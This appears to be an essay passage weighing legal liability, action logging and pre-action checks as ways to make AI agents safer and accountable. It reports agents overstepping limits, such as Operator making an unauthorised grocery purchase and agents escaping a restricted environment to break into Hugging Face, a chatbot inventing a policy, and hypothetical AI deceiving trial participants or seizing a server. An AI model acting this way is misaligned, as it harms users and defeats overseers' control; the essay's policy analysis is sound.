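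Assigning responsibility and making models safer differ most in the evidence they require. If a model causes no harm in n test runs, its true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% level of confidence. To show that the rate is below one in ten million, the developer would need thirty million harmless runs, as many as the company's agents perform in a day. A court hearing a claim about one email needs none of these runs, because it normally asks whether the claimant's account of that email is more likely true than not. Conversely, one proven leak is weak evidence of the model's rate of harm, since a very safe model and a very unsafe one could both have produced it.

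Improving the model is also only part of making an agent safe. Nian and colleagues point out that many failures come from changes in tools and outside services, updates to skills, human approvals, or the way several agents interact. They add that training a model to refuse harmful requests transfers poorly to agents. The harm often lies in the gap between the authority an action uses and the authority the user granted, which the text the model reads does not show. An instruction to delete last year's invoices looks the same whether it comes from the finance director or from a temporary worker who isn't allowed to delete anything.

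Some people who sell agents accept this division. Hron (2026) reports in *AI Is Taking Action. No One Is Accountable* that Scott White, Anthropic's head of enterprise products, told an industry group that a good model is not enough for businesses to trust an agent, and that they also need limits on the agent and a log of its actions.

An AI agent whose mistakes are easy to trace and compensate can still be much less safe than one that keeps no records. For example, a hypothetical email agent called Glass discloses confidential data in one of every hundred emails, but its company keeps a complete signed record of every message and promptly pays everyone the agent harms. A second agent, Vault, makes the same mistake once in ten million emails and keeps no records. If each sends a million emails, Glass harms about 10,000 people, who all have excellent evidence of what happened, while Vault probably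 harms no one.

Almost anyone would rather receive email from Vault than from Glass. Glass's perfect records do not make it acceptable, and an authority that saw them should shut it down. But a buyer would have trouble confirming that Vault is as good as its maker claims. Tests before the sale would give only limited support, and if an update made Vault a thousand times worse, there would be no log to show it. An agent can be reliable without records, but it is hard to know that it has stayed reliable. In the rare case that Vault harms someone, that person might still win a legal claim with their own copy of the email, as Jake Moffatt did against Air Canada with a screenshot.

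Haykel (2025) reports in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* that in February 2025, OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of Washington Post reporter Geoffrey Fowler's money on eggs without his permission. Fowler had logged the agent into his grocery account, and OpenAI's safeguards against purchases without the user's consent did not stop the order. It was clear which agent had bought the eggs and whose money it had spent. But few people would sue over $31, so knowing who was responsible would put little financial pressure on OpenAI to fix the safeguards.

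### How each aim can serve the other

Records made to settle disputes can also help developers find faults. If an agent does something harmful once in a million runs, a test of 100,000 runs will probably find no cases, while a day of the company's records will contain about thirty. Engineers can turn each case into a new test or training example, provided somebody notices the harm and connects it to the record.

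A check that stops an agent before it acts can both improve safety and help assign responsibility. Aegis, for example, blocks some tool calls and records its decision on every call it checks. Nian and colleagues argue that blocking still requires a record, because a blocked action needs an explanation and a person who overrides the block should be identifiable later. The company can also learn of a fault from repeated blocked attempts before the fault harms anyone.

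Banks have long combined the two. *Response to Consultation*, Erik P's individual submission to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, gives the example of someone who withdraws $200 on a Saturday from another bank's cash machine. Separate authorities check the person's identity, the account and the relationship between the banks before the machine pays out. The banks then use the record to settle with each other on Monday. Erik P wants agents to pass similar checks before each consequential action, including checks that consent is still valid and that a named party has accepted liability.

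Liability can also give companies a financial reason to invest in safety. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that AI developers impose risks on outsiders and do not bear the cost, and that making them pay for the harm would correct this. How strong the incentive is depends on how much of the harm a company expects to pay for. Suppose n units of safety work leave harm worth H/n, each unit costs c, and the company pays for a share s of the harm. Its total cost is

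s × H/n + c × n

which is lowest when n = √(s × H/c). If H is $1 million and c is $100, a company that pays for all the harm will buy 100 units of safety work, leaving $10,000 of harm. If most victims cannot prove their claims and it pays for only a quarter, it will buy 50 units and leave $20,000. Better records could therefore make the agent safer by raising s, even if neither the law nor the technology changed.

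Liability's effect on safety investment becomes less predictable when one firm supplies the model and others use it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that sells access to competing firms, such as travel agencies with chatbots. Competition generally leads the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profits. The provider may invest too little, because its fees do not reflect the full value of a safer model. When the provider is liable too, extra liability can raise or lower investment in safety, and the provider may pass the cost on in its fees. The paper is purely theoretical and leaves out catastrophic risks, but it gives good reason not to assume that more liability always leads to more safety.

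### Does liability change what companies do?

The United States relies heavily on the assumption that assigning responsibility makes models safer. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls tort liability, the duty to compensate people for wrongful harm, the country's "current default governance mechanism" for the most advanced AI.

Research in older fields gives only weak support to the idea that liability prevents harm. *Does Tort Deter?* (van Rooij and Brownlee, 2021) assesses reviews of studies on medical malpractice, car accidents, defective products, workplace injuries, environmental damage, and company directors' liability to shareholders. In every field except directors' liability, the studies do not settle the question.

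Many of the studies examine laws that reduce liability, for example by capping the damages that patients can win from doctors. If the threat of paying damages makes doctors careful, care should get worse after a cap. One of the reviews covered eight studies of caps on compensation for non-financial losses, such as pain, and six found no association between the caps and the quality of care. But a later study, *The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022), found that such caps were associated with more preventable adverse events in hospitals, which supports deterrence.

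AI developers may respond more strongly to liability than doctors do. A developer can correct a fault for all its customers with one change, and may face thousands of claims if it does not. A start-up with few assets may respond less, because it has little to lose. This reasoning does not show that developers and doctors actually respond differently.

There is little direct evidence about AI companies, partly because courts have rarely held them liable. Haykel notes that no US jury had found a carmaker liable for a crash involving Tesla's Autopilot until August 2025. The most suggestive case is Character.AI, which Megan Garcia sued after her son's death. In October 2025, five months after a judge let her product liability claims proceed, the company said it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to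 its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, reports that regulators were also pressing the company. The lawsuits probably contributed to the decision, but nobody outside the company can tell how much.

The families may receive compensation under the January 2026 settlement without the public learning what went wrong. Fortune (2026) reported that the court filings contained no admission of liability and that Character.AI and Google, which settled alongside it, did not disclose the details.

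Companies also change their products when nobody sues. In December 2021, an Amazon Alexa device suggested that a child touch a penny to the exposed prongs of a half-inserted plug. After newspapers reported it, Amazon quickly blocked similar answers. Fear of bad publicity would explain this just as well as fear of a lawsuit, so the effect of liability is hard to isolate. On present evidence, a government can reasonably hope that liability makes AI companies more careful, but should not rely on it as the only safeguard.

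### When the aims conflict

A developer's engineers learn most from a frank account of why an agent failed, but the same account would help a lawyer suing the developer. Disclosure rules such as the EU's may therefore deter companies from writing one.

One response would give companies immunity from liability if they accept outside audits and disclose more about their systems. Haykel calls this the "carrot", as opposed to the "stick" of lawsuits. It could make companies more open, but the person whose data leaked would lose her claim and have to bear her loss so that everyone else could be safer. A narrower rule would keep the engineers' analysis out of court but let the claimant use the log of what the agent did. US law has a similar rule for air accidents, which lets claimants use the facts gathered by the federal safety board's investigators as evidence, but not the board's conclusions.

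Recording every action also reduces privacy. To explain thirty harmful acts, the company would have to record thirty million actions a day, nearly all of them harmless. If the model becomes ten times safer, the company still records thirty million actions to explain only three harms, so the loss of privacy per harm explained is ten times greater. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that full records can conflict with the data-minimisation rule in EU law, which limits personal data to what a purpose requires.

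They suggest selective recording as one way to reduce the conflict. The company might keep full records only when an agent sends data outside, spends money or deletes something. But somebody has to predict which actions will matter. OpenAI described the RubyGems agents' tasks as benign retrieval of public information, so a company that kept full records only for dangerous-looking assignments might have missed the attack.

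Fear of blame can also lead people to protect themselves instead of fixing problems. Doctors who fear lawsuits sometimes order tests that the patient does not need, which is called defensive medicine. One of the reviews that van Rooij and Brownlee discuss linked caps on damages to less defensive medicine and lower health spending, although another review found less consistent effects. A company that deploys agents could behave similarly by asking the user to approve every trivial step. The company's log would then show that a person had approved each mistake, which would help it defend itself. But users, like Aegis's reviewers, might start approving requests without reading them, which could make the agent more dangerous.

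Some hospitals have tried to combine responsibility with repair through "communication and resolution" programmes, in which they tell the patient about an error, investigate it, and offer compensation if the hospital was at fault. *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics*, a review of 14 documents, mostly from the United States, found that such programmes may reduce claims, costs and injuries. The evidence is limited, but the approach would suit AI agents.

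The software company Cursor did something like this in April 2025, after its customer-service chatbot invented a rule limiting each subscription to one device and many customers cancelled. Haykel reports that the chief executive apologised, issued refunds and promised to label AI-written replies. Customers did not have to prove anyone's negligence to get an explanation and their money back.

### Harm that nobody can pay for

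For the worst harms, assigning responsibility afterward may come too late. If an agent helped terrorists release a new virus that killed millions of people, an intact log and a judgment against the developer would do little to repair the harm. Some irreversible harms, such as the leak of a secret, can still be compensated by a court and insured against by a company. The objection is strongest where the damage exceeds what any company or insurer could pay. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large for compensation to be feasible.

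Deterrence weakens for the same reason. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes the "judgment-proof problem", an idea from the legal economist Steven Shavell that a party unable to pay for all the damage it causes will disregard any liability beyond its assets. A company worth $10 billion loses $10 billion whether it causes $10 billion of damage or $1 trillion, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no more reason to prevent the larger disaster than the smaller one.

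Weil's answer is to charge companies for catastrophic risk when a smaller accident reveals it. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial and deceives people into taking part. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so ordinary compensation comes to $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is

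0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion

Each participant would therefore receive another $20 million in punitive damages, which courts award to punish or deter. The company would pay for the catastrophe it risked, while it still had the money and the courts still worked.

Weil concedes that this would require a change in the law. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and are reluctant to make them a high multiple of the compensation. Here they would be 200 times the compensation. The amount also depends on the chance of catastrophe, which nobody knows how to estimate well. If the jury put it at 0.02%, the punitive damages would fall to $200 million.

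The sum may also be too low, since some dangerous deployments will never lead to a lawsuit. If only one in ten led to one, the award would have to be $20 billion to have the same deterrent effect, and many companies could not pay that.

The method also fails if there is no smaller accident first. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) accepts that some catastrophic risks may give no such warning, that liability has little influence on governments, and that markets underinvest in safety research because rivals can use the results without paying. Elsewhere he acknowledges that the cheapest ways to prevent small accidents might do less to prevent large ones. For example, a company might train its agents to stop making small unauthorised purchases without making them any less likely to seize control of a server.

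Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think tort law should mostly fill gaps until regulation is in place. Weil replies that regulators also have to estimate the risk of catastrophe, and must do so before any system has failed, when they know less than a jury would. His point about information is fair, but a regulator can stop a dangerous deployment, whereas damages come after the company has taken the risk. If the first serious accident might be the catastrophe itself, it is better to act earlier on worse information.

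He also favours strict liability, under which a company pays even if it was careful, because it would reward developers for finding new safety measures as well as for using established ones. Geistfeld (2026) explains in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that many tort scholars favour it for another reason, which is that AI's opacity makes carelessness or a defect hard to prove. Better records would weaken that second argument. Geistfeld warns that strict liability would raise the total cost of insurance, and could leave the people it protects worse off if the safety gain were smaller than that increase.

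Investors could bear part of the risk in advance. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes bonds whose buyers lose their money if a defined AI disaster occurs. Developers would pay the buyers each year, and developers with poor safety ratings would pay more, which would give them a reason to improve before any harm occurred. But Reti and Weil expect the bonds to raise at most $500 million at first, which is 0.05% of the damage in Weil's example of a trillion-dollar catastrophe. One reader objected that the disasters people fear most would leave no courts to decide who gets the money.

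Nian and colleagues answer a related objection, that blocking harmful actions matters more than auditing them later. They agree that blocking matters a great deal, but argue that the software that blocks an action is also the best source of evidence about it. On this view, the work of making responsibility assignable starts before an agent acts, and some of it can prevent irreversible harm. For instance, a company could require a second person's signature before an agent deletes a backup, which would both protect the backup and record who approved the deletion. This works only for actions that pass through the check and for rules that software can apply, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face had escaped their restricted environment.

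The objection is therefore a good reason not to rely on compensation for catastrophes. Preventing those requires safer models, limits on what agents can reach, and someone with the power to stop a deployment. The objection doesn't apply to holding companies responsible for leaked emails, deleted photographs and unauthorised purchases, which they can usually pay for. Records can still help prevent disasters. The Hugging Face break-in did limited damage, and METR wants investigators of such incidents to examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Weil's punitive damages would depend on the same question, which nobody could answer without a trustworthy record of what the agents did and tried to do.
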